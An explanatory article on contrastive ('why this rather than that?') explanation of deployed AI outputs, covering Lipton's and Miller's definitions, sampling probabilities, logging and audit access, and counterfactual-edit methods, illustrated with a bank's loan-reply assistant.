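# Explaining why a deployed AI system produced one output rather than another

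## What does it mean to ask why a system gave this output rather than that one?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" by citing whatever made the difference between the two. People often ask such questions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually without stating the alternative they have in mind. A customer who asks why a chatbot refused her a refund had expected to get one, and a programmer who asks why a coding assistant deleted a file had expected it to edit the file. Philosophers and psychologists were the first to study contrastive explanation. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, later took it up.

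The computer scientist Tim Miller did much to bring it over. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people do not really ask why an event happened. They ask why it happened instead of some other event. His vocabulary comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton: the fact is the event that occurred, and the foil is the alternative that did not. Miller gives the example of a woman, Elizabeth, who opens a door because she feels hot. Her feeling hot is a satisfactory answer for somebody who expected her to keep the door shut. It is useless to somebody who expected her to switch on the air conditioning, since the heat would have explained that equally well. (Lipton also set a condition on what a good answer has to cite, roughly a cause on the fact's side with nothing to match it on the other.)

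Some philosophers doubt that every why-question implies a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. That may be right in general, but they also think that contrastive questions typically follow a surprise, and people who ask about an AI system's output have usually just been surprised by it.

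### A bank, an applicant and two possible answers

Suppose a bank uses an assistant to reply to loan applications. One applicant leaves the income field blank. The bank has just added a new policy document to its files, and the assistant's search component retrieves that document while handling her request. The assistant replies "declined". She had expected "referred to an officer", because the bank's staff had told her this happens to unusual applications.

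So the fact is "declined" and the foil is "referred to an officer". The blank field and the new document are both obvious possible causes, but nothing so far shows that either mattered.

There are also less obvious possible causes, because the assistant is more than a model. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, retrieved documents, tools, filters and sampling settings, as it runs for users. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, sorts the sources of variation by the layer at which they enter. The list below roughly follows that one, applied to the bank.

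| Part | What it does | How it could make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Computes a score for each possible next piece of text | A new version scores "declined" higher when a form has gaps |
| Instructions | Standing text that the bank places ahead of every request | A line tells the assistant to decline incomplete forms |
| Retrieval and memory | Add documents and earlier exchanges to the input | The new policy document displaces one that called for referral |
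| Tools | Look up records or run calculations | A credit lookup times out and returns nothing |
| Sampling settings | Govern how one output comes out of many possible ones | A second draw from the same probabilities gives "referred to an officer" |
| Filters and parsing code | Check the model's text and turn it into an action | A rule converts any reply without an income figure into "declined" |
| Servers | Run the model alongside other customers' requests | Tiny numerical differences tip a near-tie |

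If the filter in the sixth row caused the difference, the model may have produced "referred to an officer" all along, and studying the model would not explain the applicant's letter. Hydari and Iqbal similarly distinguish where a difference enters from where it becomes visible. In an agent (a system that uses a model to plan and take actions), the model's text becomes an action, and the action's result goes into the model's next input. One different word early on can therefore lead to a different refund decision much later.

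### Scores, probabilities and the draw

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Raising $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The system usually samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can instead always choose the top-scoring token (greedy decoding).

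Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, the top option's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2.

For the bank, pretend that each answer is a single token and ignore all the others. "Declined" has a score of 2.0 and "referred to an officer" a score of 1.0. At temperature 1 that gives

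$$p(\text{declined}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73, \qquad p(\text{referred}) \approx 0.27.$$

Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm removes the denominator:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{fact})}{p(\text{foil})} = \frac{z_{\text{fact}} - z_{\text{foil}}}{T}$$

At temperature 1, the score difference of 1.0 is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The same scores give "declined" a probability of 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2.

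The subtraction does in arithmetic what the foil does in conversation. Anything that raises both scores equally drops out. That the message is a loan application, for instance, presumably makes both replies far likelier than a recipe for soup, and it has no bearing on why the applicant got one and not the other. (Real answers run to several tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is then the product of the probabilities at each step. The principle survives, with more bookkeeping.)

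The 0.27 probability raises a different problem. If the bank ran the identical application a hundred times, about 27 of the replies would be "referred to an officer", so it is unclear how much there is to explain about any single reply.

### Four questions that sound alike

An applicant who asks "Why was I turned down?" could be asking any of several questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

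Someone may want to know why her request got one answer rather than another. The system ran only once, and the other answer, called the foil, is hypothetical. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), a more formal companion to Miller's survey, calls this an alternative question. The natural question is what would have had to differ in her case, such as a figure in the income field.

The applicant may instead be comparing her refusal with the outcome for a neighbour, whose application went to an officer. Both outcomes are real, so the bank has to compare two runs. Miller calls this a congruent question. If the neighbour also left the income field blank, the blank field may still be a cause of the applicant's refusal, but it cannot by itself explain why the outcomes differed. The bank has to look for something else that differed between the runs, such as a retrieved document, an earlier conversation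 held in memory, or the result of random sampling.

The third possibility is that she sent the same form yesterday and got a referral. Formally, this also compares two actual runs, but Van Bouwel and Weber list it separately, as a contrast within one object over time. The distinction is useful for AI systems because so much can change without the user seeing it. In her case, the new policy document arrived overnight. Providers also sometimes replace a model with a newer version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, and the user may not be told.

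Even careful experimenters can find such changes hard to confirm or explain. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 5 adopted a false claim that arrived as tool output in 14 of 24 trials on August 9 and in 7 of 24 on August 13. If nothing had changed, the chance of a gap at least that large was 0.080 by one statistical test and 0.021 by another that accounted for the different task types. The experimenters had not chosen either test in advance, so they reported both. They left the cause open, since it could have been the random draw, the identifiers in the prompts, the date or some hidden condition of the servers. A question such as "why is it different from last week?" may therefore have no available answer, and it may not even be clear that there was a lasting change to ask about.

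Finally, she may have read the bank's rules, which we can suppose send every incomplete application to an officer. Her foil is now the output that should have occurred, and this raises two questions. She can answer the first, whether the reply broke the rule, by comparing the two without examining the system's internals. The second, why the system departed from the rule, is again a causal question. The two are easily confused because an institution under challenge tends to offer a justification, which in the definition Miller adopts gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. The bank could cite a sound paragraph of policy to defend the refusal even if the actual cause was a lookup that timed out.

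### When the foil is a whole class of answers

The bank's assistant conveniently replies in set phrases, but most systems write paragraphs. "The other output" is then harder to define, because there are astronomically many alternatives and most differ from the actual output only in wording.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, sort outputs before explaining them. A classifier (a second program, or a person) reads each output and decides whether it has some characteristic, such as toxicity or a political leaning. The foil, meaning the alternative that the actual output is compared with, is then any output in the opposite category. They also point out that when the output changes after someone edits the prompt, the edit may not be the cause, because running the old prompt again might also have changed the output. They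 therefore ask about the probability that an input yields an output with the characteristic.

In practice, one estimates that probability with the behaviour rate, the share of repeated runs on the same input that show a given behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collect 30 responses to each prompt and look for unexpected behaviours among them. They then edit the prompt, sample again and measure how much the rate changes. Thirty responses give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 27%, the behaviour could easily appear between about 4 and 12 times.

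Someone still has to decide which responses count as showing the behaviour. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instructs its automated judge to give each response one of four labels, depending on whether it exhibits the behaviour, does not exhibit it, is a refusal, or is ambiguous. Suppose 30 runs yield 12 responses with the behaviour, 9 without it, 6 refusals and 3 ambiguous responses. The behaviour rate is 40% if every run counts and 57% if refusals and ambiguous responses are excluded. For the bank, a reply such as "we cannot approve this today, but you may speak to an officer" could be classified either way, and that choice partly determines what is being explained. Goethals and colleagues state that they assume an adequate classifier exists.

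### What the explainer has to work with

Whether anyone can answer the applicant depends heavily on what the bank kept in its log, the stored record of a run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that agent logs need material that conventional software logs lack, including exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents. The logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) keeps a detailed log. It stores the standing instructions, the complete context assembled before each call to the model, the request as sent, every tool call, and changes to memory and files. It also stores both the model name that the researcher requested and the one that the provider reported, because the model behind a requested name can change.

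A transcript of the conversation contains much less than this. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the interaction log, which holds prompts and replies, from the runtime trace, which holds tool calls and the use of files and other configured material. In the bank's case, the interaction log would contain the blank income field and the word "declined", while the new policy document would appear only in the trace. Someone with only the transcript would probably blame the blank field, because it is the only possible cause they can see.

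Some evidence also disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how long it lasts. A model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network while it processes an input, may be gone before the request is over. The assembled context is usually lost when the request ends unless the operator saved it, and a document store keeps changing as staff add and remove files. The model's weights (its learned parameters) and its training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer.

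Writers on auditing commonly sort investigators into those with black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box and white-box have fairly stable meanings. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), for example, associates black-box access with external researchers and white-box access with a company's internal teams. Grey-box is used so inconsistently that two auditors could both claim grey-box access and have no evidence in common. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for an investigator who has logs, prompts and document stores but no view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for a partial view of the system's operations, such as sampling probabilities or some activation patterns, and puts logs in a separate "outside-the-box" category.

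It is clearer to classify investigators by the records they have. An investigator with only query access can send inputs and read outputs. One with partial records has some of the log or some of the components. One with complete records has the inputs, versions, settings, tool calls, intermediate text and output, and can replay the run by running the system again from the logged state.

A consumer group that can only query the system could submit test applications with and without an income figure and count how many of each are declined. It could not find out which policy document the assistant had retrieved for the original applicant. The bank could, if it kept the trace, and it could also resend her request with the old document in place of the new one. But if the bank rents its model from another company, its records are incomplete, and it may be unable to verify that the model now running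 under the same name is the one that declined her.

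## When does an answer explain the difference?

Suppose the bank kept complete records and can replay the application as often as it likes. It tries the form with and without an income figure, and with the old and the new policy document. Suppose also that the same input always gets the same reply, so chance plays no part.

| Income field | Policy document retrieved | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | New | Declined |
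| Blank | Old | Referred to an officer |
| Filled in | New | Approved |
| Filled in | Old | Approved |

The top row is the applicant's case. The blank field and the new document both caused her refusal, since changing either one would have changed the reply. But she wants to know why the assistant declined her rather than referring her, and the blank field is a poor answer because the assistant would have referred her to an officer if it had the same blank field and the old document. Philosophers have been trying since about 1980 to say exactly why a true cause like this one fails to explain the difference.

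### Contrast classes and relevance

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, used the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" to show how much an asker can leave unsaid. The asker may wonder why Adam did not throw the apple away, why he did not choose another fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. Gijsbers (2011) points out in *Explanation and determination* that "because he was hungry" may satisfy someone who expected Adam to throw the apple away, but it does not explain why he chose an apple.

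In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Van Fraassen (1980) gives a why-question three parts. The topic is what happened, the contrast class is the set of possibilities it belongs to, and the relevance relation specifies what kind of reason the asker wants. The question presupposes that the topic is true and every other member of the class is false. In one of his examples, a host explains his tower's height by saying it has one foot for each year Marie Antoinette would have lived by 1930. An engineer asking about the height would presumably want a different kind of reason.

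Kitcher and his co-author Wesley Salmon objected that without constraints on relevance, any answer could count as an explanation. If van Fraassen adds constraints, he must accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena, which he would not want to do. The lack of constraints matters to the bank's customers because a bank that could choose its own relevance relation could pass off a justification as an explanation. David Lewis and Peter Lipton avoid this problem by requiring the answer to cite a cause.

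### Lewis's proposal and Lipton's objection

Lewis asked why he had gone to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford. He proposed citing a cause of what happened (the fact) that would not have been a cause of the alternative (the foil), had the alternative occurred. The invitation from Monash passes this test because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends helped bring him to Monash, but it fails the test because he had good friends in Oxford too. Lipton sets out this proposal in *Making a Difference* before attacking it.

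Lewis's proposal correctly rules out the blank income field, which would also have been a cause of a referral. Lipton objects that the proposal counts too many causes as explanations. Suppose Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still meet his requirement, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

The same thing could easily happen at the bank. If the search component had retrieved both documents, the assistant would have had one instruction to decline incomplete forms and another to refer them. The instruction to decline would still be a cause of "declined" and would not have been a cause of "referred". But the applicant could fairly reply that the assistant also had an instruction to refer her.

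Switching from particular causes to types of cause does not help. Suppose that Lewis never travels without an invitation. A trip to Oxford would then also have had an invitation among its causes, so "Monash invited me" would fail to explain the difference even if only Monash had invited him.

Under Lipton's own rule, the Difference Condition, one explains why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the actual history of not-Q. Monash's invitation explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, because Oxford did not invite him. In the applicant's case, the assistant had an instruction to decline incomplete forms but none to refer them, which explains why it declined hers rather than referring it. The blank field does not explain this, because a referral would also have needed a blank field, and her form had one.

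Lipton modeled this condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one possible cause that they do not share. Lipton admits that his version is unfinished. He does not define "corresponding" (it is obviously irrelevant that Cambridge did not invite Lewis, but one cannot tell why from the condition). He also leaves open which differences to cite when there are several, some of them working against each other. This will be the usual situation with a deployed AI system.

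### One question or two?

Dennis Temple denied that contrastive questions need a special theory, because "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a fact with two parts. According to Miller, Lipton replied that this demands too much, because explaining "P and not Q" requires explaining both P and not-Q, whereas people can often answer the contrastive question while knowing only a few of the causes.

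In Lipton's example, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, though it may not explain why he went out at all. Carroll, who defends Temple's position, insists that the preference also explains why Lipton went out. Gijsbers answers with a man who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more. This man's preference explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre.

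According to Gijsbers, someone answering a contrastive question may take for granted that one of the two things was going to happen. Temple's side could add that permission to its theory, but then explaining P would already explain not-Q, and the "and" would be redundant. This seems right, and it fits the bank example well. The assistant approves every complete form, so anyone who takes "declined or referred" for granted has already taken the blank field for granted.

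Temple's reading looks more plausible when the fact and the foil could both have happened. The standard example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Smith developed paresis and Jones did not, but both could have, since Smith's illness did not protect Jones. Lipton uses this case against Lewis. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Jones, so it meets Lewis's test even if Jones also had syphilis. Under the Difference Condition, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not have syphilis.

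According to Gijsbers, both Lipton and Carroll misread the paresis example. It contains two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. The same generalisation about syphilis answers both, but we have to apply it twice, once to each man. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. By contrast, a single application of "the best essay wins" explains why Jones rather than Smith won first prize for an essay, because only one of them could win.

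The distinction tells the bank how much it has to show. An applicant who asks why the assistant declined her rather than referring her needs one explanation. If she asks why her neighbour got a referral, the bank has to show that the same rules produce both replies. (Few people with syphilis ever develop paresis, so one may doubt that syphilis explains Smith's case at all; the same doubt arises over any output drawn at random.)

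Gijsbers adds that the answer needs a contrast too. "This salt dissolved because it was hexed" is a bad explanation, since unhexed salt dissolves just as well. But suppose a sorcerer's apprentice meant to pick up silicon dioxide and picked up hexed salt by mistake. "Because it is hexed salt" is now a good answer, because the relevant contrast is between salt and silicon dioxide. Similarly, "because the assistant retrieved the new document" is incomplete until the bank says what it is comparing the new document with. The bank's trials compared it with the old document, so they do not show what the assistant would have done with no document.

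### What naming a foil achieves

Mill's investigator compares Smith with Jones because nobody can observe Smith as he would have been without the disease. Lipton writes that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself. He concedes that his condition applies easily only where there are two actual instances, and is harder to apply to a particle that a field deflects from a straight path, where the foil is what would have happened without the field. With software, an investigator can come close to the experiment that Lipton thought impossible by replaying a request with one document exchanged.

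Even then, "what would have been different if the assistant had not declined her?" has no definite answer. She might have filled in the field, or the search component might have found the old document. A foil narrows the question in two ways, which Lipton calls focussing and fixing. It picks out one of the many ways the fact could have failed to occur, and it holds constant whatever the fact and the foil have in common, including things the asker does not know about. If someone asks why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, the answer is the drought, because India lacked food reserves in those years too. If they ask why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not, the answer is the lack of reserves.

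A complete explanation can be less useful than a contrastive one. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke, whose owner is given a full deduction of the smoke from laws of nature and prior conditions. Many of those conditions also keep the engine running, so removing one might only stop the car. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A record of every calculation in a language model's run would have much the same drawback. It would show that the output had to follow, but not which of the billions of numbers mattered for the difference between that output and the alternative.

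### Miller's definition

Miller formally defined the Difference Condition using the structural causal models with which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes. In a structural causal model, outside circumstances fix the values of some variables, and a function computes each of the others. Overriding a variable with a new value and recomputing whatever depends on it shows what would have happened otherwise. The bank's table is a small model of this kind, in which the reply is a function of the income field and the document.

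In the version that Miller adopts, a set of values is an actual cause of an event if the values and the event both occurred, if different values would have prevented the event while chosen other variables kept their actual values, and if no smaller set would do. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause. The answer to "why P rather than Q?" is then a pair, $\langle X = x,\ X = y\rangle$, that meets five conditions:

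- $X = x$ is a partial cause of the fact.
- The foil did not occur.
- In some hypothetical variant of the situation, $X = y$ is a partial cause of the foil.
- No variable has the same value on both sides of the pair. This is the Difference Condition.
- No larger set of variables meets all of these conditions.

For the foil "referred", the hypothetical variant is a run with the old document. In that run, the blank field and the old document both cause the referral. The field is blank in both runs, so the answer contains only ⟨new document, old document⟩. If the applicant had expected approval, the variant would be a run with the income field filled in, and the answer would be ⟨blank, filled in⟩. The answer would omit the document because the assistant approves complete forms with either one.

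Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. It labels one picture a bee rather than a fly because the animal has a stinger rather than none and four wings rather than two. Its six legs and five eyes are also causes of "bee", but flies have them too. Miller proves that if an answer includes all the contrastive causes that are consistent with one another, replacing their values with those of the foil (here, "fly") will produce the foil. An investigator can test this by replaying the case with the replaced values. Changing only the wings would produce "unknown", because the program has no category for an animal with a stinger and two wings.

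The definition also covers foils that could never have occurred. If a filter blocks every referral, no hypothetical variant leads to a referral, so no pair meets the conditions. Miller thinks the right response then is to say the foil was impossible.

For "why P here but Q there?" both outcomes are real, so nobody has to construct a hypothetical run. One takes partial causes of P in one situation and of Q in the other, and removes what they share. The two situations may even involve different models. In that case the answer can cite a changed function as well as a changed input, which is what the applicant would need if the bank's supplier had replaced the language model overnight. (For a pair to count as an explanation, and not only as a cause, it must also tell the asker something she did not know.)

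All of this assumes the explainer already has the causal model. The bank's table has four rows, but nobody has anything comparable for a language model with billions of weights. Miller's definition therefore defines a correct answer without providing a way to find it.

### A defect and its repair

In *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, McAreavey and Liu (2023) found that Miller's definition can give absurd results. In one of their examples, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes, or if somebody drops a match where benzine has spilled. The person asking why there was a fire rather than no fire knows that lightning struck, but not whether anyone dropped a match. She is sure that if anyone did, there was benzine. Miller's definition gives four answers, including that nobody dropped a match, rather than somebody dropping one. All four are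 about the match or the benzine, and none mentions the lightning.

The fault lies in the definition of ordinary, non-contrastive explanation that Miller took from Halpern and Pearl. It requires an explanation to be new to the asker, so "lightning" alone does not qualify. "Lightning, and nobody dropped a match" does, because it adds an irrelevant fact she did not know to a real cause. Halpern later replaced this definition, and McAreavey and Liu rebuild Miller's contrastive definition on two alternatives. Halpern's newer version requires the cited events to be sufficient for the outcome in every situation the asker considers possible. Borner's version requires the cited events to form a sufficient cause together with facts she is already certain of.

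With either replacement, "lightning rather than no lightning" becomes an answer, but so does the trivial "there was a fire because there was a fire". Halpern has an optional condition that removes such trivial answers, but in this example it also removes the lightning answer.

McAreavey and Liu also show that Miller's definition and both repaired versions follow the same procedure, provided that the fact and the foil cannot both be true. The procedure takes part of an ordinary explanation of the fact and part of an ordinary explanation of the foil in a hypothetical variant, then keeps the variables whose values differ. A contrastive definition can therefore be no better than the ordinary definition it is built on. This lends Temple's reading a little support, since the procedure starts from two ordinary explanations, but it then removes what they share, a step that Temple's reading doesn't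 account for.

### Keeping the common ground in the answer

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, credit Lipton as a partial inspiration but do not delete the shared part. Their framework uses logical formulas and answers "why P?" and "why not Q?" together. For two cases $S$ and $S'$, where $S$ has property $\varphi$ and $S'$ has property $\psi$, it looks for three formulas such that

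$$S \models \theta \wedge \chi \models \varphi \wedge \neg\psi, \qquad S' \models \theta' \wedge \chi \models \neg\varphi \wedge \psi.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails". The formulas $\theta$ and $\theta'$ state the difference, and $\chi$ states the context common to both cases. The three formulas must be as short as possible in total, and among equally short solutions, the one with the longest $\chi$ is preferred. This puts shared material in the context and keeps the two explanations similar in form. In an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog, for instance, "cannot fly" belongs in the context, if anywhere, because it helps to separate both animals from crows but not from each other.

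For the applicant and a neighbour whose incomplete form was processed with the old document, $\theta$ is "new document", $\theta'$ is "old document" and $\chi$ is "income field blank". A letter that includes $\chi$ is arguably better than one that gives Miller's pair alone, because it tells the applicant that the document mattered only for incomplete forms. When there is only one case, $S'$ is left open and the task is to find a $\theta'$ that would lead to the other outcome. In a variant, the task is to find the smallest change to the actual case.

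The framework uses entailment, so its answers are causal only if the formulas describe how the system actually produces its outputs. Answers are also hard to compute for large systems. Geibinger and colleagues prove that even in simple propositional logic, the two-case problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems.

### Working out which foil the asker means

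Each of these definitions needs a foil as input, and people seldom state one. When a journalist asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people avoid Sutton's mistake. They recruited 200 people in the United States and wrote 15 short scenarios, including one in which Sally opens a window. One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. Three other groups never saw the why-question and instead judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

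Judgments about what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three kinds of judgment also correlated strongly with one another, which makes their separate contributions hard to measure. However, a second analysis, of the individual choices, gave the same ranking. In that analysis, judgments about what could happen next predicted the choices less well than treating all three options as equally likely. People seem to work out the foil by looking back from the outcome, not just by asking what the questioner would have predicted beforehand.

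Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling 50 answers for each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched the human group's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. The models' judgments of what could have happened instead predicted their choices of foil less well than human judgments predicted people's choices, and Qwen's judgments barely predicted its choices.

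These numbers are weak evidence for ranking the models, since Llama's lead over GPT-5.2 amounts to two scenarios. The models also had to answer with a single letter, with no room to reason, and newer models may do better. All the questions concerned people's everyday actions and offered three ready-made foils, whereas a bank's customer could have almost any foil in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil themselves. The bank's assistant could also name the foil in its reply, as in "I declined your application instead of referring it because...". An applicant who had expected approval would then at least notice that the assistant had answered a different question.

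## Which change to the input would have produced the other output?

Once the applicant has named her foil, the bank can search for an explanation by trial and error. It changes her application and reruns the system until the output is the one she expected. The changes that produced that output are a candidate explanation. This method requires only the ability to run the system on altered inputs, not a causal model, so it works on systems far too large for Miller's definition.

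Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people who receive automated decisions. In their example, a loan applicant is told that the bank refused the loan because they earn £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. They thought a statement like this could help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

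### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues find the edited input $x'$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f(x')$ is the score the system gives the edited input, and $y'$ is the score the asker wanted. The squared term measures how far the edited input's score is from $y'$, and the distance $d(x,x')$ measures how far the edited input is from the original. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is small, the best solution leaves the application almost unchanged. The search therefore solves the problem for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the score is close enough to $y'$.

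The choice of distance matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between one person's value for feature $k$ and the median value. Dividing by it puts income and late payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

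They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7, a search using plain squared distances raised the average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. A search using the distance above kept her average at 2.7 and raised her exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

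### One refusal, two true explanations

Suppose a lender uses the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.04 \times \text{income in thousands} - 0.5 \times \text{late payments} - 1$$

and approves any application that scores 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and one late payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, so the lender refuses her. Suppose also that the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 1 for late payments.

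| Edit | New score | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 37.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| No late payments | 0.2 | 1 |

Either edit reverses the refusal, so it is true to say either "you were refused because you earn 30 rather than 37.5" or "you were refused because you have one late payment rather than none".

The income edit is the smaller one only because of how much the other customers' incomes vary. If they varied less, with a deviation of 5, the income edit's distance would be 1.5 and the late-payment edit would be smaller, even though the applicant and the formula were the same.

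A search that treated late payments as an ordinary number would return neither edit. It would propose 0.4 late payments, at a distance of 0.6. Wachter and colleagues ran into this with race, which their data coded as 0 or 1 and their search changed to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Their remedy was to run the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and keep the closer result. (The squared term has a quirk of its own, since it penalises overshooting. Taken literally, it would advise a customer with no late payments to cut her income to 25 so as to score exactly 0.)

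In any case, the size of an edit is a poor guide to what the applicant needs. She cannot undo a late payment, but she may be able to earn more, so the income edit is the better advice. If the late payment is the lender's clerical error, however, she needs the late-payment edit, because it shows that correcting the record would reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several edits, partly because a single one may rest on a fact that is both correct and impossible to change. Their search can produce several because it starts from multiple random points, which can lead to different solutions.

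Later tools let the user restrict the search. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a program that lets users enter background knowledge as linear constraints, such as "late payments cannot fall" or "income may rise by at most 10". It also accepts incomplete cases. Given only that an applicant has one late payment, such a program could report that approval starts at an income of 37.5, which gives the applicant more information than a single edited form would. However, REASONX works directly only on decision trees. For any other kind of model, it needs a tree that imitates the model, and the quality of its answers depends on how closely the tree does so.

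### Explaining by what is absent

Some edits only add information to the input. A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia in a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever because the patient has no chills and brings up no sputum. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow the medical term "pertinent negative" for a feature whose absence keeps a classification from changing. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of present features that is enough to produce the classification. In the bank's case, the missing income figure is a pertinent negative for "declined", since adding it changes the reply.

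Their Contrastive Explanation Method looks for the smallest addition $\delta$ to an input $x_0$ that changes its class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,f_\kappa(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The term $f_\kappa$ is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, but it stops falling once another class leads by a margin $\kappa$. The two middle terms keep the addition small and confine it to few features. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild realistic examples. It rebuilds inputs unlike those examples badly, so a large error marks an edit as unrealistic. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights of the terms.

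The realism term is included because the same mathematics produces adversarial examples, in which changes too slight for a person to notice make an image classifier give a completely different label. Such a change is a small edit that flips the output, but a person learns almost nothing from it. With the term included, the edits to handwritten digits became easier to recognise. For example, a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 turned it into a 5.

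Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts to assess explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives. These rates measure how often the explanations seemed sensible to the experts. In a separate check, adding the pertinent negatives changed the network's classification every time, which bears on whether the explanations were true of the network.

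The method picks whichever other class is nearest, which may not be the one the asker wants to know about. For example, the network rated one invoice medium risk, and the method reported that it would have been high risk if the vendor had been on a list of forbidden parties. That does not explain why the invoice was not rated low risk. A small change would let the asker name the foil, the class they have in mind, and would use its score in place of "the best score of any other class".

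With that repair, the method is very close to Wachter and colleagues' method. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation. The two methods then differ mostly in presentation, and "because you gave no income figure" may well be easier to follow than "if you had given one".

### Editing a text

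Editing a text means replacing words with other words, rather than changing a number by an amount such as 7.5. The edited text has to read naturally, or the output may change merely because the input has become gibberish.

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) train a second model, the editor, to make the changes. First they hide the words in training texts that most affect the classifier's score, which they locate using the score's gradient (how fast it changes as each word's internal representation changes). The editor learns to fill the gaps, given the surrounding text and the label, and so learns what kind of wording goes with each label.

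MiCE then searches for an edit. It hides part of the text to be explained, puts the foil's label in front, and uses the editor to generate 15 ways of filling the gaps. It uses a binary search over the proportion of text to hide, up to 55%, to find a small one that works. It keeps the three candidates for which the classifier gives the foil the highest probability and edits those again, for at most three rounds, stopping when the classifier outputs the foil.

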